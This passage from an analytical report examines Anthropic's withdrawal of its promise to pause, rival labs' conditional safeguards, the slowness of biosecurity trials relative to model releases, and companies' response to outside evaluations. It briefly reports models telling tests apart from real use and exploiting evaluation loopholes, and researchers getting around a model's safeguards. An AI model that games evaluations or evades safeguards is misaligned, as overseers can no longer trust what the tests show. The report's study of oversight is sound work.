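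OpenAI's slowdown is an exception in the other direction, because the company largely kept an expensive promise. The circumstances were unusual. Its models had just attacked other organisations, the White House was paying attention, and another dangerous incident would have been a serious embarrassment before a share offering. In the model's terms, the loss from breaking the promise had become large and immediate. This suggests that labs can keep expensive promises when the danger is visible, but it gives little reason to expect the same restraint before a first accident.

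A count of kept and broken promises would not settle the question. Watchdogs look for breaches and companies publicise their own restraint, so promises that labs keep quietly are the least likely to be noticed. Researchers would need a complete list of promises, drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes, with the due date and expected cost of each. They could then compare promises with the same expected cost but different due dates, to separate the effect of cost from the effect of how far away the due date is.

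## Why did Anthropic withdraw its promise to pause?

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop building more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew the promise on February 24, 2026, having never had to pause. The promise had relied on researchers and governments keeping up with the company. Researchers needed to establish when a model had become dangerous, and Anthropic hoped that governments would eventually hold its rivals to similar rules.

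### The 2023 policy

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. It covered only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

| Level | Kind of model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Poses no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program | None |
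| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities but is too unreliable to be much use, such as Claude 2 | Protection against opportunistic thieves; training to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of being able to copy itself | Security that most criminals could not defeat; experts must try and fail to obtain dangerous help |
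| ASL-4 | Left undefined until Anthropic was ready to train an ASL-3 model | Left undefined |

Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards for that level were ready. Scaling means making models more capable. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

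The policy included a safety margin. Anthropic would test a model each time its effective computing power had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. It aimed to design the tests to trigger a warning when the model was still at one-sixth of the dangerous level. A model that narrowly avoided a warning could therefore grow fourfold before the next test and still be below that level.

Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined because it expected any early definition to go out of date. This was reasonable, but it meant the company had promised to meet the most expensive requirements before it knew what they were.

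Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would not treat a dangerous model as acceptable just because other companies had equally dangerous ones, since that could start a "race to the bottom". The policy allowed looser rules only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

### Changes before and after the withdrawal

Anthropic has revised the policy eight times. The list below comes from the company's own change notes.

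| Version | Date | Main changes relevant to the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Lengthened the testing interval to six months; dropped the fixed sixfold margin |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Dropped the duty to define the next level in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Withdrew the promise to pause |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Made clear that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
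| 3.2 | April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission, request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revised the threshold for automated AI research |

Anthropic lengthened the testing interval because research took longer than the policy allowed. In its notes on version 2.0, it admitted that it had completed its latest tests three days late. It had also found that the three-month schedule pushed its teams to test more often but less well.

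Version 2.0 also widened the exception for competitors so that it no longer required an extreme emergency, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI. In a footnote to version 2.1, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

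### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help experts create new biological weapons, Anthropic plans to apply at least its existing ASL-3 protections to a wider range of uses. It recommends that the industry go further and secure model weights against most government hackers. Williams and Freund note that the old policy presented this higher standard as Anthropic's own obligation, and that the company did not lower any protection already in place.

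Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes two situations in which the company will still delay development. Both involve "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until it can match them.

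These promises do not cover a close race against careless rivals. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, that is when a lab has the most to gain from cutting corners. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it does not promise to.

Version 3.0 replaced the old promise with a Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular Risk Reports. The roadmap lists public goals with target dates, and Anthropic describes these goals as ambitious but not binding. One goal was to build an automated system that could find ways around Anthropic's biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme. Anthropic judged its own success, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal on October 6, 2026, almost three months early.

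### Have the Risk Reports appeared on time?

Risk Reports are due every three to six months, and Anthropic has met that schedule so far. It published the first with version 3.0 in February 2026 and the second on August 14. A third is due by mid-February 2027. The schedule does not depend on model releases, but Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

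In its second report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters that it had missed, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a cybersecurity blogger. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) adds that the company disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5.

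A report published on time can still reach unsound conclusions. Anthropic's first report rated the risk from AI models automating research as very low. METR (2026) reviewed the section on this risk, with access to unpublished material, and found that the report did not adequately support the rating. Anthropic allowed the review voluntarily, since its policy requires one only when a report on a highly capable model is heavily redacted or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

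### Anthropic's reasons

In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explained that unclear tests, slow governments and unachievable safeguards had together made the old policy unworkable.

Anthropic had expected to know when a model crossed a threshold. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing them did not show that the risk was high, and a slower laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Anthropic could add safeguards as a precaution, as it did in May 2025 when it first applied ASL-3, but it could not use such uncertain results to persuade competitors or governments to do the same.

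Tests of AI research ability were also becoming harder to interpret. On February 10, two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic said Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully replace an entry-level researcher at the company. It added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it wanted. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped the entry-level researcher threshold and kept a more demanding one.

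Anthropic had also hoped that governments would recognise the dangers by the time models reached the higher levels. It now found that governments cared more about competitiveness and economic growth, and that discussion of safety had made little progress in Washington.

A single company might also be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cited a study by RAND, a research organisation, which found that security against the most capable government hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

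Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the original idea in 2023 and later led the rewrite at Anthropic, also wanted to remove the pressure that the old rules put on the company's judgments. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop development. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He does not think this led the company to make any unreasonable judgments.

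An if-then commitment of this kind gives the people who assess a model a reason to find it harmless, and a larger promised sacrifice makes that reason stronger. Independent assessors would have less to lose from an unwelcome result. Outside testing might therefore have reduced the problem without ending the promise, but it would not have made the safeguards easier to build.

Karnofsky writes that the lack of regulation was not a recent discovery, contrary to one possible reading of the announcement. He says he had pushed for the change for about a year, mainly to correct design flaws. Slow government may therefore help explain why the old policy failed, but not why Anthropic changed it that February.

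### Did Anthropic break its word?

Anthropic had always allowed itself to amend the policy. Karnofsky argues that people were wrong to read it as an unbreakable promise, although he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this understates what happened. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he credits the company with admitting in advance that it would not keep its commitments, but argues that it still broke promises people had relied on. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. One senior employee, Evan Hubinger, had publicly rebuked a critic for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear. After the change, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy stated them clearly.

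Habryka nevertheless considered the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. A company can be right to drop a promise and still deserve blame for making it, particularly if the promise helped it recruit staff and gain the trust of people worried about AI.

Mowshowitz also sees a large difference between the old exception for competitors and the new policy. The old exception let Anthropic lower its safeguards only if a rival had crossed a threshold without adequate protection or was about to, whereas the new policy lets Anthropic cross one first.

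Williams and Freund had mixed views of the change. They first reacted negatively because it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying the details, partly because they had never thought the company was likely to pause. They preferred an honest withdrawal to a promise Anthropic would not have kept, and they valued the new reports, especially their coverage of models used only inside the company.

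They remained worried that Anthropic still largely assessed itself and that other companies might use its example to weaken their own policies. They suggested less demanding promises that Anthropic could have made whatever its rivals did, such as keeping a minimum number of staff on its safety goals or requiring board approval before releasing its most capable models.

Anthropic's safety framework still received the best grade in the Future of Life Institute's index a few months later. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned their promises to pause, so Anthropic's lead may be due as much to the weakness of its competitors' policies as to the strength of its own.

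Mowshowitz later admitted in *Anthropic Risk Report* to having been wrongly sceptical of the Risk Reports, because Anthropic had revealed problems that it did not have to disclose. But Mowshowitz still expected any lab to change a threshold that a model had crossed if the lab thought the model was harmless. On this view, the reports provide useful information but do little to restrain the company.

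### What had the other labs promised?

Anthropic's main competitors had made their own safeguards conditional about a year earlier. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommended certain safeguards for the whole industry, because they would do little good if only one company adopted them. It warned that its own adoption might depend on what other developers do.

OpenAI's April 2025 clause is narrower. OpenAI may relax its requirements in response to a rival's release only if it confirms that the risks have changed, announces the adjustment, and keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

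OpenAI therefore starts with a strict standard and may relax it in response to a competitor, as Anthropic did before 2026. Under version 3.0, Anthropic starts with a lower standard and promises to raise it if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two approaches might produce similar safeguards when competition is intense. They differ more when nobody knows what competitors are doing, because OpenAI's strict standard would still apply but Anthropic's higher standard would not.

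Karnofsky predicted in February 2026 that no frontier lab would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI's slowdown of Astra that August is a partial counterexample, because no other lab had agreed to slow down with it. But the slowdown was brief, and Anthropic's old policy could have required a much longer pause. Karnofsky thought protecting model weights from government hackers might mean pausing for years.

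### Calls for a joint slowdown

The four biggest labs jointly endorsed a slower pace of development in September 2026. In its October 19 roadmap, Anthropic then promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

On November 30, Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposing principles for AI legislation and listing steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei urged the federal government to provide for pauses in training. Such a rule would also apply to Anthropic's American competitors, which would remove much of the disadvantage of stopping alone.

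Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks without waiting for the others. It wanted time to improve protections against unauthorised hacking by its models, and Amodei said the delay could be longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Reports differ on what the company delayed. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general releases, while *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) refers to training. The difference matters because a company that delays only a release can keep making its models more capable in the meantime.

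The delay appears to have been voluntary. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as its current policy on December 2, and that version does not require a delay when better protection against hacking is needed. Withdrawing the promise therefore did not stop Anthropic from holding back a model.

Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit being wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. A six-week pause is a weak test of that promise. Anthropic's shares also rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), so investors do not seem to have expected the delay to do much damage.

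### Competition or short time horizons?

Competition explains the withdrawal better than impatience does. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had already made their safeguards conditional, and Anthropic could not make them pause if it did. Karnofsky said a long pause might have been a good idea if the rest of the industry had behaved similarly, which he considered implausible. He believed some companies close behind would see a pause as a chance to overtake Anthropic. A lab that cared greatly about the distant future could also decide against pausing if it thought its rivals were less careful.

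But Anthropic was responding to a race that it expected. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful developers moved ahead, "has not yet arisen". The exception in the old policy would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had crossed a threshold without them. Karnofsky's reasons for not waiting were that the old rules were already distorting the company's work and that a last-minute change would have set a worse example.

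The timing also fits time inconsistency. The promise had already helped Anthropic's reputation, and the hardest part to keep was approaching. According to Karnofsky, the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. Nobody outside Anthropic could make it keep its word. The board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company had left its detailed promises out of the Frontier Compliance Framework it wrote for California's law.

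The evidence for a short time horizon is weaker. Anthropic gained freedom immediately, while Mowshowitz warned that any loss of trust would make agreements harder in later years. That exchange would appeal to an impatient company. But Anthropic says it is staying in the race to keep influencing how others develop and regulate AI, which is also a long-term aim. Because that argument suits its commercial interests too, we can't tell from it how much the company cares about the future.

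Differences in speed contributed to the withdrawal, even if nobody was impatient. Anthropic reached ASL-3 only twenty months after publishing its policy. By then, researchers still could not say clearly how dangerous its models were, and Congress had not passed a law binding its competitors. With better tests or a law that covered every lab, Anthropic would have had less reason to fear pausing alone.

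A federal rule of the kind Amodei now wants would help distinguish between the explanations. If the rule applied equally to Anthropic's main rivals and Anthropic still tried to postpone its own obligations, competition would no longer be a good excuse.

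## Can safety research arrive in time to affect decisions?

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause partly because nobody could say clearly how dangerous its models were. Good evidence on that question takes time to gather. A lab usually has only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while a careful experiment with human volunteers can take more than a year. By the time the results come out, the lab has often replaced the model.

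### From funding to publication

A study of AI risk first needs a design and funding. If it involves volunteers, an ethics board must approve it, and the researchers usually try out the tasks on a small group before they recruit participants and collect and analyse data. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, warns that such studies can take months to plan and run.

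AI researchers normally post a preprint, a version that no journal or conference has yet reviewed, as soon as they finish writing. This lets policymakers read the results sooner, but without the reviewers' corrections. Peer review adds months, and journals often take longer than conferences. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, took submissions for its December 2025 meeting until mid-May and announced decisions in mid-September. A team that tested the newest model in April would have waited about five months for a decision and nearly eight for the conference.

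Research that uses existing evidence is faster. Anthropic published its first Risk Report in late February 2026. METR published its critical review of one section on May 8, about ten weeks later and a month before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. That was enough time for METR to point out weaknesses in Anthropic's argument, but not to run a large new experiment.

Evaluators who test a model before release have to work even faster, and their work can suffer. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find that outside evaluators often get limited model access, information and time. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

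### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on questions about laboratory problems in their own specialities. This did not show that a beginner with o3 could do the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that directly in a trial run by the nonprofit research group Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

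The study recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI. A random draw then gave 77 of them access to the internet and AI models, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. Participants worked alone in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June 26 and August 22, 2025.

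Participants attempted five tasks, three of which represented the core steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus and received safety training, but had to find their own methods and choose their own materials. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The AI models ran without their usual safety filters because the trial was meant to measure what the models could do.

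Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed all three core tasks, so luck for one or two participants could have changed which group did better. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without it. With so few successes, the study had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of finishing.

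They therefore pooled the results from all five tasks. Their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 times (a harmful effect) to 2.62 times. The trial is better evidence against a very large benefit than against a modest one. People with AI also tended to get further through each task, even when they did not finish it.

Some of the difficulty was in using the models. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. In the DNA task, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials, errors that a beginner would struggle to notice.

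### How old were the models?

The participants started with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. They gained access to GPT-5 for the last 12 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five, so most of the trial tested older models. Luca Righetti of METR, a senior author of the trial, counted four frontier releases during its run (METR (2026)).

Hong and colleagues posted their preprint on February 18, 2026, almost six months after the trial's last session. By then, GPT-5 was six months old and Claude Opus 4 was nine. By the end of February, the three companies whose models the trial used had released at least ten newer ones. Anthropic had released five, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). OpenAI had released GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex, and Google had released Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

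A second study of novices, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), came out the following week and had also used o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Participants worked on biology problems on a computer, and those with AI did better than those with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts. The two studies are compatible, since giving a correct answer on a screen requires different skills from keeping cells alive. But neither study could show how much the models on sale in February 2026 would help novices.

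The laboratory work took eight weeks, but Righetti writes that the whole trial needed the full attention of four people for more than a year. A repeat should be quicker because the tasks, approvals process and methods of analysis already exist. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading labs, announced in *Latest from the FMF* that biosafety and national security experts would review the results before publication and decide when to release them. This delay is harder to remove because skipping the review could make dangerous information public.

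### Did the results come too late for Anthropic?

When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, it said it had supported "an extensive wet-lab trial" but that the results were ambiguous. It did not name the trial. It also said that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic said it was co-sponsoring a large laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, together with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics. That study was almost certainly Active Site's, because Hong and colleagues list the Forum and Sentinel Bio as funders, and their design closely matches the one the Forum described. Anthropic's only earlier laboratory trial, in 2024, had just eight participants.

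The Active Site trial was too late to inform Anthropic's main decision about biological risk. The company applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, a month before the trial's first session. It relied partly on a quicker trial of its own, in which volunteers had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. On average, experts scored plans written with Claude Opus 4 at 63 percent and plans written with only the internet at 25 percent. This 2.5-fold improvement was slightly below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8-fold.

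Nine months later, Anthropic still cited that result in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, because it had not repeated the trial with the newer model. It said it saves expensive trials for weaker models, whose level of protection is still undecided. That is a reasonable use of money, since Opus 4.6 would have ASL-3 safeguards whatever the trial found. But it left Anthropic without an up-to-date trial to show governments or competitors when it needed to persuade them that the danger was real.

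The Active Site results could have supported looser safeguards, since they showed less benefit from AI than many experts expected. But they applied to models that Anthropic had already surpassed. The trade publication Forkast reports that Anthropic judged that the later Fable 5 could significantly help a malicious user.

The trial did change what some experts believed. Before seeing the results, biologists and superforecasters predicted that 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the internet group would complete the core tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that the forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the results and one another's forecasts. Righetti adds that several people lowered their estimates somewhat.

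### Would more frequent trials help?

Righetti proposes large trials about twice a year, in addition to the quick tests that labs run on each model. One such trial cost $1.9 million, which is within the range of what leading biology question sets cost. Most of that cost would stay the same however many models the participants used. Righetti considers skilled staff harder to find than money.

Even regular trials would produce somewhat old evidence. If a trial started every six months and reported its results four months later, the evidence would be four months old when it appeared and ten months old just before the next results replaced it. At the pace of 2025 and 2026, OpenAI would release about four flagship models in those ten months.

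Righetti acknowledges that this is tolerable only if a lab can correct its mistakes and the possible harm in the intervening months is small enough to accept. A company that runs a model on its own computers can tighten safeguards after a worrying trial, but it cannot recall weights it has published. Because reliable filters take months to build, Righetti argues that labs should develop them before a trial shows they are needed.

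Slow testing is also a problem for models that the public cannot yet use. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of how Anthropic assessed chemical and biological risks, warns that tests requiring lengthy expert judgment may become impractical or outdated. The reviewers were especially concerned about powerful models that a company uses internally, which may have no release date. They also thought Anthropic needed more experts, since only three had judged how far its models could help with chemical weapons.

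### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to decide what to do while this research is under way, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society unprotected when serious harm occurs. The Collingridge dilemma is similar, but it concerns how difficult a technology becomes to change. The evidence dilemma would exist even if change stayed easy, because a government might not know which change to make.

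Acting early has drawbacks. Safeguards against biological misuse, for example, also block ordinary questions about health and science. According to Forkast, Anthropic later retrained Fable 5's filter to better distinguish misuse from ordinary questions, and it then diverted roughly 85 percent fewer harmless biology questions to a weaker model. Anthropic was able to act on weak evidence and correct the mistake within months, but an unnecessary law would probably take longer to fix.

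Faster testing would ease the dilemma only if the tests were reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes in evaluations. A lab could therefore finish its tests on schedule and still miss a dangerous ability. Finding out why a test fails requires more research, which may take longer than the test.

More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, and outside specialists, national representatives, companies and civil society groups reviewed drafts. The first two editions were about a year apart, which is quick compared with major international assessments of climate science. But the writers said a yearly report could not keep pace with the subject, so they issued two shorter Key Updates in October and November 2025.

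The February 2026 edition also dated quickly. It listed gold-medal performance on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, among the previous year's notable advances. Seven months later, OpenAI published its solution to a Millennium Prize problem. The edition's assessment of which risks exist and how companies manage them will probably stay current longer than its account of what the best models can do.

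The United Nations has set up its own scientific panel on AI, which is also due to report yearly. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 edition to risks from the most capable models, partly to avoid duplicating the panel's broader work. The narrower scope should make frequent updates easier, but governments have to look elsewhere for evidence on topics such as bias and privacy.

### How release schedules shape research

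Release dates may also influence which questions researchers study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five leading companies and six US universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. The team used an AI model to sort the papers into eight subjects, and searched a larger set of papers on generative AI for words connected with high-risk uses.

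Company research had increasingly concentrated on work that labs can do before a release, such as testing models and training them to behave as intended. Work on problems that appear once models are in use, such as bias, had declined. Only about 4 percent of the companies' generative AI papers dealt with high-risk areas such as medicine, finance and misinformation. Universities produced 53 papers on misinformation and companies produced eight, with credit for joint papers divided between them.

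A test that finishes before launch can help a company's managers decide whether to release a model. A study of how a chatbot affects its users over a year ends too late for that decision, and by then the company may be selling a different chatbot. The company also has less reason to publish a study that could embarrass it or help someone sue it.

But release schedules cannot be the whole explanation, because universities do not sell AI models and still devoted only 6 percent of their papers to the same high-risk areas. One reason may be that companies rarely share their records of how people use their products. Strauss and colleagues also blame a long-standing concern with existential risk, which does not suggest a short time horizon but does direct attention to the model itself and away from everyday use.

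The study is an imperfect guide to what companies research because it counts only published papers, and companies may keep useful results to themselves. Publications fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may have been withholding work for competitive reasons. The study's keyword search of titles and abstracts will also miss some relevant papers.

More recently, in December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team shifted towards safety work that can produce useful results within 18 months, as Jack Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Anthropic has recently released at least five flagship models in 18 months, so that horizon is long compared with a release cycle, but it is short for a young science whose researchers may need years to find out whether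 an approach works.

The team may care as much about the distant future as it did before the new deadline. Even patient researchers have good reason to prefer methods that will be ready within a few years if they expect very powerful models by then. If they are wrong about the timing, they may have neglected work that would have been more useful.

### The case for slow research

Research can remain useful long after the models used in it are obsolete. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described a way to train AI systems using people's judgments of their behaviour. They tried it on simulated robots and Atari games. Five years later, OpenAI used the same basic method to train ChatGPT. If the researchers had studied only the risks of products on sale in 2017, they might never have developed the method.

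The biology trial's method may also prove more useful than its findings about mid-2025 models. Experts had disagreed about how well novices would do without AI, and the trial provided a measured baseline. If a later trial finds a much larger gap between novices with and without AI, researchers can use that baseline to tell whether AI has become more helpful or the volunteers were better. Hong and colleagues also showed that tracking each step of a task reveals progress that counting finished tasks would miss.

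Some evaluation methods become less useful as models improve. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined eight labs and found that models had rapidly reached high scores on all commonly used public biology tests. On one test of virology knowledge, human experts average 22 percent, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48 percent and even the much older Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 40 percent. Labs can still use the test to compare models' knowledge, but it can no longer help them argue that a model is safe.

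A comparison between two groups of people should remain informative for longer, because when only 6 or 7 percent of unaided novices succeed, there is plenty of room to measure an improvement. But this design tests only whether AI helps novices. Righetti points out that testing whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons would be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define. Researchers who wait to design that study until a model seems capable of helping experts will probably be too late.

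Slow research does little to help a manager decide whether to release a particular model next week. It is more useful for decisions that recur, such as how to train models, which tests to trust and where to set a capability threshold. Labs and governments have to fund this research before they know which of those decisions it will improve.

### Do companies act on outside findings?

Even timely research makes no difference if companies ignore it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, looked for public evidence of what happened after outsiders reported a problem. It covered 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, universities and other organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

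A minority of those findings, 211, described a safety problem in a particular company's model, and the authors judged that 179 of these posed a significant risk. For 154 of the 179, or 86 percent, they found no adequate public response from the company. To count as adequate, a response had to be a specific measure in proportion to the problem, such as a new safeguard, and the company had to say publicly that the finding had prompted it. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one led to binding action.

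These figures probably understate the influence of outside research. A company may fix a flaw without crediting the person who found it, or keep quiet to avoid helping attackers. It may also have known about the problem already. The study shows that outsiders usually cannot confirm that a company acted, not that it did nothing. This inability to check is still a serious weakness when companies ask the public to trust their voluntary commitments.

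Outsiders also do only a minority of the testing that companies report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the safety documents that companies publish with new models. The companies had done 68 percent of the evaluations internally. A few outside groups appeared repeatedly, and some received money from the companies whose models they helped assess.

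Some labs are starting to bring outside researchers in earlier. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR, to carry out evaluations from within the company. Assessors already inside could start work long before a release date. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

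Outside findings can affect decisions within days when they are concrete and someone has the power to act on them. For example, the Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which led the Commerce Department to restrict the model three days after its release. The researchers had an advantage over Active Site because they only had to show that the safeguards could fail, not measure how often a novice would benefit.

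The Belfer Center study does not distinguish findings that came too late from findings that companies could have used but did not. Researchers could investigate the difference by comparing how companies handled problems reported before a model's release with how they handled similar problems reported afterwards. If companies fixed most of the early ones, faster research would be a good remedy. If they fixed neither kind, the more likely problem would be that nobody can require them to respond.

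## How has climate policy held governments to distant goals?

A 2008 law obliges British ministers to reply every year to an independent committee of climate advisers, whereas AI companies rarely have to answer outside researchers who find a problem with a model. Governments have tried arrangements like Britain's for decades, because the worst harm from greenhouse gases comes long after the decisions that cause it. Some of these arrangements have survived several changes of government, but one lasted two years.

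### The tragedy of the horizon

Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, named the problem in a 2015 speech to insurers, *Breaking the tragedy of the horizon*. He argued that the worst effects of climate change will come after the business cycle, the political cycle and the period that officials such as central bankers are mandated to consider. Central bankers look about two years ahead when they set interest rates, and up to about ten when they judge whether the financial system is stable. Once the threat to banks falls within those ten years, it may be too late to prevent climate change.

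Delaying emissions cuts makes them steeper later, because warming depends on the total amount of carbon dioxide emitted over time. Suppose a country emits 10 units a year and can emit only 100 more in total. If it starts now, it can cut its emissions steadily to zero over 20 years. If it waits five years, it will have used half of the 100 units and will have only 10 years to reach zero, so each year's cut must be twice as large.

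Carney contrasted this with the tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a resource they share. Climate change is also a commons problem, because a country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost and shares the benefit with every other country. A broken climate promise may therefore be due to competition rather than short horizons, as with AI.

According to Carney, insurers were among the most determined supporters of early action, although many of their policies are short-term. They were already bearing the harm, as their annual losses from weather, adjusted for inflation, had risen from about $10 billion in the 1980s to about $50 billion.

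Carney left climate targets to elected governments. He proposed that companies disclose their emissions and plans so that investors could account for distant risks early. He also warned that a sudden change of policy could itself damage the financial system, and argued that starting early on a predictable path would be safer.

### How the UK Climate Change Act works

Britain already had a law meant to provide such a path. Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008 with support from all the main parties. It works in five steps:

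1. The Act sets a target for 2050. This was originally an 80 percent cut in greenhouse gas emissions from 1990 levels. In 2019 Parliament raised it to 100 percent, or "net zero", which means that Britain must remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as it still emits.
2. The government sets carbon budgets, which are caps on total emissions over five years. It must set each one about twelve years before it begins. The budget for 2033 to 2037, for example, became law in 2021.
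3. The Climate Change Committee, an independent group of experts, recommends the level of each budget. Ministers can choose a different level, but they must publish their reasons.
4. The government must publish its policies for meeting the budgets.
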